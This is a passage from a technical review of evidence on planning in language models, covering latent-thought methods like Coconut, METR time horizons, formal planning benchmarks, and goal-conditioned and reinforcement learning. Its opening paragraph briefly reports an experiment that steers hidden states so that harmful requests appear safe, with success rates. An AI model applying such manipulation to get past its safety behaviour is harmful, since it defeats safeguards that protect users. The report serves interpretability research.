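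In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found directions in the hidden states that separate harmful requests from safe ones, and used them to shift the reasoning so that a harmful request looked safe. With Llama 3 8B, this succeeded for 50% of requests when they altered the written reasoning and 5% when they altered the latent thoughts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% and 9.6%. Attempts to change a model's personality also worked far better through written reasoning. These results concern where a model stores information about safety or tone, and have little bearing on whether latent thoughts contain steps of a solution.

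Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages models to learn superficial cues. They trained Llama 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which the correct option was C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original data. They also trained Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, after adding passages about the right answer. Accuracy was close to 100% when the test passages pointed to the right answer, 13% with no added passages, and almost zero when the passages pointed to a wrong answer.

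Reliance on the passages rose sharply after the first round of training, when thoughts began to replace text, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the thoughts. But the model had also had more training by then, and they did not train a model without thoughts on the same data for the same length of time. The passages were such a reliable cue in training that a model without thoughts might well have learned to rely on them too.

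### How thoughts can matter a little

Aswal and colleagues ran a more precise version of the exchange, using activation patching to insert the thoughts from one question into the model's run on another with a different answer. If the thoughts determine the answer, the model should then give the answer it gave to the first question. On ProsQA, inserting even the full set of thoughts had essentially no such effect, while inserting states from the question had a strong effect. On GSM8K, the full set of thoughts had the strongest effect of any part of the input in the GPT-2 Coconut model.

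Aswal and colleagues then looked for the few directions within each thought to which the loss was most sensitive. Removing these directions from a ProsQA model's thoughts left its accuracy unchanged, but amplifying them by up to 100 times changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, and that calling them "used" or "bypassed" is too crude. This is fair as a description of what the model could do, but a thought amplified 100 times is unlike anything that occurs in normal use, so the experiment does not support the claim that GPT-2 solves ProsQA by searching in its thoughts.

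Their controls also weaken the evidence for the claim. The model with fixed pause tokens reproduced the search-like probabilities but was no worse at ProsQA when they removed the tokens, so the pattern can appear at positions the model doesn't need. One Coconut model, the GPT-2 trained with its stages partly mixed, did depend slightly on its thoughts, with accuracy falling from 96.0% to 91.8%. But its probabilities showed the opposite of the pattern a search would produce. Llama trained the same way showed no such dependence.

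### Arithmetic

On GSM8K, the latent thoughts of fine-tuned models appear to contain steps of the calculation. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* gives the example of a problem in which Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The researchers converted each of GPT-2's thoughts into its most likely tokens. The top token was 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords) at one thought, 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus) at a later one, and 70, the answer, at the end.

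They searched for complete solutions of this kind among the ten most likely tokens at each thought. When GPT-2 with Coconut answered correctly, they found a valid solution 93% of the time, counting solutions that took numbers directly from the question. In the other models they studied, the figure was 65% to 71%. They found solutions to other problems of the same length only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five such solutions to look for.

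The researchers also changed a number in the question and checked whether the matching thought changed to the new result. For example, if Carmen had solved 4 crosswords, the 30 should have become 40. GPT-2 passed all three such checks at every step of a solution for 67% of its correct answers. The rate for Llama with Coconut was much lower. The researchers caution that finding a solution in the thoughts does not prove that the model uses it.

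They found calculations done one after another, not several routes explored side by side. Aswal and colleagues likewise seldom found two intermediate results in a single thought. Cui and colleagues' sampling experiment also gave evidence against a breadth-first search on this task.

Even on arithmetic, the drop in accuracy when latent thoughts are removed overstates what they contribute. Llama with pause tokens fell from 26.8% to 3.9% accuracy when Aswal and colleagues removed the tokens, even though these are the same for every question and carry no results from one token to the next. The model may have needed the extra positions for computation, or the unfamiliar format may have disrupted it. The GPT-2 Coconut model trained on mixed stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without thoughts, perhaps because it went back to writing out its steps.

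The models that could answer directly, with latent thoughts or with written reasoning best show what latent thoughts add, because they had also been trained to answer without them. On GSM8K, GPT-2 trained with Coconut was 0.3 points less accurate with latent thoughts than when it answered directly. Across all four combinations of model and method, latent thoughts changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points. Written reasoning was more accurate than latent thoughts in all four, by up to 29.3 points. So a model can come to depend on latent thoughts without becoming much more accurate by using them.

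### Models trained from scratch

The evidence for search is much stronger in small models trained only on the puzzles. *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports that the latent steps of a two-layer model gave most weight to the correct next node but kept substantial weight on its neighbours, and that the weight moved along the route over successive steps. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a comparable network.

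The fall in accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% without thoughts is not decisive, because 13.8% is far below the 50% that guessing between two candidates would give. These models learn to output the node i steps along after i thoughts, so with no thoughts they may well output a node near the start instead of one of the candidates. The fine-tuned models only had to rank two candidates, so the two tests are not quite comparable.

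The number also varies between training runs. Over three runs, two-layer models averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. Deeper models depended on their thoughts less:

| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 17.3 |

A two-layer network can follow only a short stretch of a route before it has to feed its result back, while a deeper one can do more in a single pass. For the 12-layer models, the gap varied so much between runs (standard deviation 26.8 points) that it is hard to tell whether they needed their thoughts at all. The paper's main text, which relies on single runs, says extra depth does not lead to shortcuts. But its appendix says deeper models can extract the answer without thoughts, and the three-run averages support the appendix.

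Width seems to matter more than depth for keeping several candidates at once. A 2-layer model with hidden states of 768 numbers scored 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with hidden states of 320 numbers scored 72.4%, though both had about 15 million parameters. This fits Zhu and colleagues' construction, which needs enough dimensions to give every node its own direction.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, followed the candidates through six thoughts, mainly in Zhu and colleagues' model. Nodes deeper in the graph tended to gain support at later thoughts, as expected if a search were advancing through the graph. The rank correlation was 0.833, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order.

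Their most useful experiment tested whether the less likely candidate tokens matter. Partway through the reasoning, they replaced one thought with the vector for its single most likely token, and the model then made much slower progress towards the answer. When they moved the thought the same distance in a random direction, progress was largely unaffected. So the thought contained something useful beyond its most likely token, as the superposition theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy after removing every thought, because this test kept the model's usual format.

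*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) adds a case where the thoughts and the training stages are both necessary. On random trees, models with both got between 97.6% and 99.9% of answers right. A model with the stages but no thoughts got 49.0%, and one with thoughts but no stages got 47.8%. On ProsQA, by contrast, the stages are enough for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

### Does pretraining make a model commit to one token?

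*The Illusion of Superposition?* proposes a reason for the difference between fine-tuned models and those trained from scratch. During pretraining, a model predicts one definite token from a series of definite tokens, so it learns representations that keep tokens apart. Given a vector that mixes several tokens, it treats the vector as the nearest single token.

The researchers tested this on Pythia-1B, an ordinary pretrained model. They chose several tokens at random, averaged their input vectors with equal weights and fed the result into the model. At each layer they measured the entropy of the implied prediction, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when one token has all of it. The entropy dropped sharply in the last layers, but it stayed high throughout in a copy of the network with random weights. The researchers also tested versions of the model saved at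 different points in pretraining and found that the drop developed gradually.

They also examined Soft Thinking, a method that needs no further training. At each reasoning step, the model receives a probability-weighted average of token vectors instead of one chosen token. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, replacing this average with its most likely token barely changed the hidden states (cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means identical directions). The change was small because one token already dominated most averages. Their mean entropy was 0.18, about that of two tokens with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045. Equal mixtures of the top three tokens also collapsed in the middle layers.

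These experiments show that pretrained models handle mixed inputs badly, which is unsurprising because they were never trained on them. They are weaker evidence about commitment in general. The cross-entropy loss penalizes misplaced confidence, so it doesn't reward certainty as such. A trained network has lower entropy than a random one partly because it has learned something about what comes next. A token with a low probability still has a score, and the hidden state may carry that score to the next step.

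The researchers themselves conclude that next-token training can't be the only cause, because a two-layer model they taught to write out its reasoning before Coconut training still kept several candidates in its thoughts. The fine-tuned models also differ from the two-layer ones in depth, vocabulary and exact training targets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining on text.

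A pretrained model can still rely on its latent thoughts. Cui and colleagues tested CoLaR, which trains each thought to match a compressed version of the written steps. With Llama, adding noise to the thoughts reduced CoLaR's ProsQA accuracy from 98.2% to 60.9%, and without any thoughts it did little better than guessing. But on GSM8K, 100 samples from a GPT-2 trained this way contained only 3.2 different answers on average, compared with 15.8 for their improved Coconut. Cui and colleagues see a trade-off, since close supervision makes a model rely on its thoughts but leaves less room in them for alternatives. SIM-CoT, which is also closely supervised, fits this less well. It produced 13.6 different answers, and noise lowered its ProsQA accuracy by only 5 points with GPT-2 and 2.4 with Llama.

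### What is left of the implicit value function

Very little evidence still supports Hao and colleagues' claim in the setting where they made it, GPT-2 on ProsQA. The numbers they called values were probabilities of the next written step, and the model can usually answer without the latent thoughts those numbers were computed from. It may still compute something like a value while reading the question, but none of these experiments tested for that.

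Small models trained from scratch seem to carry several candidates forward and to need them. That supports a parallel search, but such a search doesn't need a value function. The best sign of a value function is still the extra weight on nodes that lead to the answer. Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to think that the model can tell when it has found the right answer. Once the right answer had taken the lead, later thoughts overturned it in 15.6% of cases and restored it after it had slipped in 16.1%. A model that could reliably estimate each candidate's worth should restore the right answer much more often than it overturns it.

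Chen and colleagues also measured something that really is a value, this time in fine-tuned models doing arithmetic. They stopped a model after t thoughts, sampled answers and recorded the fraction that were right, G_t. They then defined the progress still to come, out of K thoughts in all, as

Ω_t = (highest of G₁ to G_K) − (highest of G₁ to G_t).

Suppose the fractions after each of six thoughts are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. After the third thought, the best so far is 0.5 and the best overall is 0.7, so Ω₃ is the difference, 0.2, and continuing is worthwhile. The fourth thought reaches 0.7, so Ω₄ is zero, and the last two thoughts lower the fraction to 0.6.

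A separate program learned to estimate Ω_t from the thoughts so far and used the estimate to decide when to stop. On MultiArith, a set of simple word problems, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 with Coconut from 71.7% to 78.9%. On GSM8K it made little difference (27.7% against 27.1%). The thoughts and the predictions made from them therefore contain some information about how well the reasoning is going.

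It is less clear that this is an implicit value function. The program's inputs included the model's confidence in its current answer, and a rule based on confidence alone did nearly as well in most comparisons and better in some. More importantly, the added program makes the estimate. Without it, the models run through all their latent reasoning steps and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so they do not appear to use this information to decide when to stop.

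### What this can say about ordinary pretraining

None of these experiments directly tests whether predicting ordinary text teaches a model to plan. The models trained from scratch never saw ordinary text. The fine-tuned models did, but their behaviour on ProsQA also reflects training on thousands of worked solutions, with a schedule that hid the steps one by one. If these models had searched in their latent thoughts, the schedule might have been the cause. They mostly don't, but that may be because the task can be solved without latent thoughts, and it isn't evidence of how the same models would write a story.

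The experiments on Pythia-1B and QwQ-32B come closest to testing ordinary planning, because those models had no Coconut training. But the researchers gave them averaged vectors, which a language model never receives when it writes normally. It receives the token that the program picked, and it can still attend to its earlier hidden states. After writing "an", for example, it can use the state from which it predicted both "an" and "a", including anything that state contained about accountants, auditors and bankers. Writing one word therefore does not force the model to discard the alternatives, and an experiment on ordinary planning would have to look for them in those earlier states.

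## What long tasks and reinforcement learning show

The plans researchers have found in hidden states reach a few words ahead, or at most one line of verse. Yet commercial systems that write one token at a time now complete tasks with hundreds of dependent steps. Next-token prediction is only part of how developers build these systems, so their success has several possible explanations.

### Work that takes a person more than a day

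METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 it was about an hour for the best public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

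METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR's results also count against the popular argument about compounding errors. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had the same 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them. So most of the agent's failures came from particular tasks it could not do, and fewer from a constant risk of error at each step.

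The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The increase from one hour to 27 hours is above that range, so the similar difficulty within it cannot explain the increase. However, Fithian's data predate METR's new tasks.

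Models do worse when a program cannot check the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's own agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

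### Formal planning problems

In a formal planning problem, a system gets a starting state, a list of permitted actions and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A program can check the answer exactly. For several years, studies found that language models failed even on small planning problems. PlanBench, a common test, includes problems about stacking up to five blocks, each solvable in 16 moves or fewer. Such problems are no longer hard for the better models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems without any special planning software. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between the sets.

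Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. They generated 360 new ones in eight domains and gave the models no tools. They also made an obfuscated version in which random strings replaced every meaningful name. For comparison, they ran conventional planning programs, which the names do not affect. These are the numbers of problems solved:

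| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a familiar puzzle behind the random strings. But it never did so in four of the eight domains, and there it still solved 134 problems, compared with 141 when the problems used ordinary names. Memory of similar puzzles therefore can't account for most of its success.

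Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. But a long plan doesn't always require much lookahead. When rearranging stacks of blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This works from any starting position, so the model doesn't need to compare plans. The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as Spanner, where a worker walks one way along a corridor and needs spanners at the far end. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems, but picking up every spanner on the way is enough to solve them.

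Sokoban is harder to solve with such rules. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so an early move can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the failure becomes obvious. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for the best conventional planner. But the problems were new, and the model solved its 15 without a separate program to search for solutions.

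### What this refutes

Writing one token at a time does not prevent a system from reaching a distant goal, so those who concluded from it that language models could never produce long valid plans were wrong. These results do not address LeCun's broader doubts about acting in the physical world, because the planning problems come with a complete written description of every action and its effects.

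The results are much weaker evidence of what next-token prediction taught the models, because current systems have also had reinforcement learning and write out long reasoning before they act. METR's agents also have tools and work in a loop that shows them the result of each action. An agent that can run a program can read the error message and try again instead of predicting whether the program will work. This is a good way to reach a distant goal without planning the steps in advance.

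Corrêa and colleagues removed the tools but not the reinforcement learning or written reasoning. They think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its lead over GPT-4.1. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The explanation is plausible, but models from different generations also differ in size, data and other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

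### Writing the plan down first

Written reasoning can remove the need for hidden lookahead. On the path-star graph, the model had to write "12 40 9 22" and could not determine which arm to start on. If it can write notes first, it can trace the path back from the goal as "22 9 40 12", one lookup at a time, and then copy the notes in reverse. The model can then make the hard first choice, 40, by copying a number already in the text.

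Each token in this procedure depends on a simple operation on earlier text, and next-token training teaches that kind of prediction well. Teacher forcing does no harm either, since the model will have its own earlier notes to read when it works alone. The whole system still plans, because it chooses 40 based on where 40 leads. But the plan is in the text, so a researcher who looked for it in the hidden states before the first note might find nothing.

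Notes also let a model search forwards and abandon dead ends, but this takes more steps. On a graph with five arms of 20 nodes each, including the shared centre, tracing back from the goal takes 19 lookups. A model that tries the arms in random order visits three of them on average, or 57 nodes. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly wrote substantially more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

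Writing down intermediate work helps a model only if the problem breaks into manageable steps. It helps little when the model has to begin a document with a very large number and then give its prime factors, because no known sequence of easy steps is short enough.

A model also has to learn what reasoning to write down. Published text usually leaves out the working that produced it. A novel doesn't include the novelist's notes, and a proof seldom mentions failed attempts. Developers can write worked examples and train the model on them, as Hao and colleagues did for ProsQA before they replaced the steps with vectors. Or they can let the model try many lines of reasoning and reward the ones that end in a correct answer.

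### The same graph with two kinds of training

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares next-token training with reinforcement learning in a setting simple enough to analyse. It uses a fixed graph of 100 nodes and a one-layer transformer. Each text names a start and a target, then gives a path between them. The model first learned by next-token prediction from ten randomly generated paths for each of about a fifth of the possible pairs, and was tested on the other pairs.

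Their analysis assumes that the model's prediction depends only on the target and the current node. The best possible next-token predictor then reproduces the frequencies in the data. If seven training paths to node 50 go from node 8 to node 3 and three go from node 8 to node 61, it gives those steps probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If no training path to 50 passes through 8, the loss doesn't constrain the model's prediction at 8 for that target. The data might show elsewhere that 8 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 50, but the objective doesn't require the model to combine the two facts.

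Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised training memorises which nodes occur together. This follows partly from their assumption that the model can store a separate answer for every combination of target and current node, whereas real networks share weights between combinations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues, however, found that models trained only to predict the next token could find paths they had never seen through a graph they had memorised.

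For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues had the model generate its own paths and gave a reward R of 1 for a valid path to the target and 0 for any other. In the basic method, called policy gradient, the loss for a path is

−R × Σ ln p(next node).

When R is 0, the path adds nothing to the loss, and when R is 1, the formula is the ordinary next-token loss. So this form of reinforcement learning is next-token training on the model's own successes. It has an advantage because the model generates, by chance, correct paths that were missing from the original training set, learns from them and then explores further. In the experiments, more training on the original paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while reinforcement learning raised it.

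The same formula shows that a model that never succeeds gets no signal from the method, so pretraining must first make success reasonably likely. Karan and Du's results with sampling suggest that it often does.

Policy gradient also kept narrowing the model's output after the model had learned to solve every training pair. The model ended up producing only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually fell. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved more variety but limited the model's accuracy on the training pairs.

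A one-layer network that has memorised a map is very different from a commercial system that is given a new problem in its prompt. Wang and colleagues also ran their method on a graph of block arrangements, and reinforcement learning again captured the permitted moves better. But each arrangement was a single token, so the model never had to work out the effect of a move from a description.

### Training on its own output without a reward

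Unlike next-token prediction, reinforcement learning trains a model on text it wrote itself and rewards it for success. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains the model on its own text without rewarding success. The model writes several short continuations of a real text, each only eight tokens long in the experiments. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation, and the real one, into a list of numbers called features. Training then pushes the features of the model's continuations towards those of real text.

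Each continuation gets a score equal to

2 × (its similarity to the real continuation) − 2 × (its average similarity to the model's other continuations).

Suppose that similarity is 1 for a match and 0 for unrelated texts, and the model has written three continuations. A continuation that matches the real text scores 2 if the other two are unrelated to it, and 1 if one of them duplicates it. The second term, which penalizes duplicates, keeps the model from writing the same thing every time, which is the problem Wang and colleagues found with policy gradient.

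Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it matched or beat reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests, although it used no tests itself. It also predicted real code better than ordinary fine-tuning did, measured by cross-entropy, while reinforcement learning made those predictions much worse. The full objective the researchers give includes a cross-entropy term, although they present the improvement in prediction as surprising because their method does not optimise cross-entropy.

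With ordinary fine-tuning, the gap between the features of generated and real text grew steadily with length, which is direct evidence of drift when a model has to continue its own output. The new method reduced the gap at every length measured, including lengths far beyond eight tokens. Some of what people credit to rewards may therefore come from training the model on text it generates. The method resembles Cao and Vempala's proof, in which a small program that can tell generated text from real text over a short window provides a way to improve the model, but it uses the frozen network to make the comparison.

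This is weaker evidence about planning because eight tokens are too few to set up a distant outcome, and HumanEval problems require short functions. The method also trains the model to imitate existing text, so it cannot reward a solution that nobody has written. Reinforcement learning can reward such a solution if a program can check the result.

### Estimates of success

Policy gradient makes successful steps more likely without training the model to estimate how promising a situation is. Some versions train a separate network to do this, but only as an aid during training. Wang and colleagues also studied Q-learning, which is common in game-playing systems but rare in language models. It trains the model's output scores to estimate the future reward from each possible next step.

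They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for any step between nodes with no edge between them. Under their assumptions, the score of a possible next node settles at

(1 if an edge leads to it) + (1 if the target is reachable from it) − 1.

On the small map, for a traveller going from S to G, A scores 1, B scores 0 because it leads only to dead ends, and X scores −1 because no road from S goes there. A second good road from S would also score 1 and would not change A's score. With Q-learning, the model also kept a variety of correct paths and did better on new pairs than with policy gradient.

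The result depended on checking every step. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete valid paths, the reward did not identify which step had made a path invalid. In theory, all the scores for a given target then converge to the same value, except the score for the target itself. Accuracy in the experiments fell almost to zero.

A language model's hidden states could still contain an estimate of success even if no one trained the model to output one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) looked for such an estimate in models that write out their reasoning. Probes could predict from the hidden states whether an answer was correct, and using a probe to decide when to stop the reasoning saved a significant number of tokens. Without the probe, the models often kept re-checking correct answers, and the paper concludes that they make inadequate use of the information in their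 hidden states.

That conclusion is less certain than the finding. If developers reward correct answers and ignore length, another check is worthwhile whenever it is more likely to catch a mistake than to introduce one. So a model could have a good estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, use that estimate, and still keep checking when it is 95% confident.

The early-stopping experiment also resembles the one by Chen and colleagues because a separate program reads the states and makes the decision. The experiment doesn't change the states, so it can't show whether the model itself acts on them. To test that, a researcher would have to lower the estimate in the middle of a sound solution and see whether the model backtracks, then raise it in a faulty one and see whether the model continues. The changes would also have to leave the model's other knowledge of the problem intact, because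 a model that has lost track of the question may backtrack too.

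## Conditioning a language model on a goal

Reinforcement learning makes a model favour an outcome by rewarding that outcome. Goal-conditioning leaves the model as a predictor and adds information about the goal to its input. The model then predicts what comes next in texts that go on to reach that goal, rather than in texts generally. If it does this correctly, the probability it gives each token depends partly on how likely that token is to lead to the goal.

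### The formula

Let s be the text so far, a a possible next step and G the event that the text reaches the goal. There are two ways to write the probability that the next step is a and the text then reaches G:

P(a | s) × P(G | s, a) = P(G | s) × P(a | s, G).

Dividing both sides by P(G | s) gives Bayes' rule for this case:

P(a | s, G) = P(a | s) × P(G | s, a) / P(G | s).

The first factor, P(a | s), is the probability the predictor ordinarily gives step a. The second, P(G | s, a), is a value, the chance of reaching G after step a if the text continues as such texts usually do. The divisor is the same for every step and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

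Suppose that step A comes next in 90% of cases in the training text and step B in the other 10%, and that the goal G follows A 1% of the time and follows B 60% of the time.

| Step | Ordinary probability | Chance that G follows | Product | Probability given G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.87 |

The products sum to 0.069, which is the overall frequency of G. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column. Conditioning on G raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.87.

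A system that maximised its chance of reaching G would choose B every time. The conditioned model still chooses A 13% of the time, because 13% of the texts that reach G go through A. This is harmless if the model also writes everything that follows and keeps conditioning on G correctly, since even texts that start with A then reach G. If later events are outside its control, it reaches G with probability 0.13 × 0.01 + 0.87 × 0.60, or about 52%. Always choosing B would reach G 60% of the time, and the unconditioned model would reach it 6.9% of the time.

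Running such a model with and without the goal lets us recover relative values. Adding the goal multiplies B's probability by 8.7 and A's by 0.145, so B is 60 times as likely as A to lead to G. Unlike the soft value function, this ratio doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant. A model that conditions correctly must therefore represent the value, at least in the difference between two of its outputs. But it could have simply memorised that B usually follows a mention of G. Only correct answers for new combinations of goal and situation would show that it computes something equivalent to a value. Coconut's answer distributions have the same ambiguity, because they correspond to the left side of the formula, which is the product of habit and value.

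### Training on records labelled with their outcome

Researchers have tested this idea most directly on agents that play games and control simulated robots. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style network on recorded behaviour. Before each action, the record lists the current state and the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in the record. The network learns to predict the action. To use it, a person enters a high return as the first return-to-go, and a program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it.

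The goal G is then "the remaining reward will be R". Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the formula above for this case in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as the policy that produced the data, reweighted towards actions that led to the target return.

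In the simplest demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks on a fixed graph, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. When they asked the network for the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. A plain next-token predictor trained on the same walks would have wandered as the data did. So predicting the next step can produce goal-directed routes from aimless data, provided the data record how each walk turned out.

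They also trained the network on 1% of a large collection of Atari play. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) learns a value function explicitly.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Same network without returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
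| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On nine datasets of simulated walking and hopping, the averages were 74.7, 63.9 and 46.4. Adding the returns clearly helped on these datasets but made little difference in Qbert and Seaquest.

Some of the gain may come from imitating the better records. Chen and colleagues also trained networks that were not given returns, using only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. In most environments, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as the best of these networks. The formula predicts this, because conditioning on an outcome gives the same probabilities as discarding every record that lacks it.

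### Goals that are rare in the data

If no record reaches G, the formula divides zero by zero, and the model's output depends entirely on how it generalises. A goal that occurs only rarely causes trouble too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, if the target return is set up consistently, the average return falls short of it by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step, and at least a fraction α of the records achieve the target. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the records achieve the target, it is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. If ε is zero and the target is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal with unlimited data.

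With limited data, the method can fail even in a fully predictable environment. In an example from the same paper, each correct action earns a reward of 1 on a good branch and 0.5 on a bad one. The recorded agent acted correctly 10% of the time on the good branch and 50% of the time on the bad one. A return of k requires k correct actions on the good branch, which has probability 0.1ᵏ. On the bad branch it requires 2k, which has probability 0.25ᵏ. For k = 3, the return is about 16 times as likely on the bad branch, so conditioning on it makes the model choose that branch more often than the good one.

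Only returns above H/2 point to the good branch, because the bad one can't produce them. Their probability is at most about 10^(−H/2), so with H = 20 steps it would take about ten billion records to find one. A method that works backwards from individual steps needs each useful step to appear somewhere in the records, but doesn't need any record of a complete success.

For the same reason, conditioning has trouble joining parts of different records. Suppose some travellers go from S to A and then to a dead end, while others start at A and reach G. Working backwards from G gives A a high value, and therefore S too. But no record that starts at S reaches G, so a conditioned predictor has no example to follow from S. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return-conditioned methods can't generally combine records in this way, even with infinite data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),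 a textbook, still lists this as a limitation. A network could sometimes get around it by generalising, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models did when they found unseen paths through a memorised graph.

Brandfonbrener's team also tested neural networks on moving a point around a plane, using data from a random walk that drifted away from the goal. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no walk earned a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned networks never learned to earn one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal. On standard benchmarks, methods with explicit value functions clearly outperformed return-conditioning in mazes that required joining recorded paths. Return-conditioning did well on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, most of them fairly skilled.

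Asking for a proof that nobody has written conditions the model on a rare goal. Reinforcement learning can generate new successes to learn from, but a model trained only on existing text has to extrapolate from that text.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Conditioning on success also gives credit to choices that succeeded by chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with three actions that the recorded agent took equally often. One always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the records with a reward of exactly 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from that gamble. A model that conditions perfectly on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

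⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not help, because the model already correctly predicts what people did when they ended up with 1. Those people include lucky gamblers, so what they did is not necessarily a reliable way to get 1.

Paster and colleagues prove when conditioning on a goal is reliable, assuming unlimited data. Knowing that an agent reached the goal must not change the probabilities of how the environment responded to its actions. The gambling example doesn't meet this condition, because every gamble in the records with a reward of 1 paid off. Their method, ESPER, sorts records into groups that don't depend on luck, such as one group for each action, and labels each record with its group's average return. A model that conditions on an average of 1 chooses the safe action.

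They compared the methods on the gamble and on two games with chance in them, on a scale where 1 is the best possible average:

| Task | Conditioned on actual return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats dependence on luck as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

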